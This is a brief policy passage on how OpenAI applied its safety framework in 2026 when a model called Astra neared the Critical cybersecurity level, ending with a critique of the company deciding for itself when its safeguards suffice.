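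The 2025 framework was still in force when OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework and described the stronger safeguards it would use to release the model.

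OpenAI treats irremediable harm as a reason to restrain its own development, but its framework does not bind other developers or give OpenAI authority over them. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, although people who never agreed to the risk would share in any permanent loss.
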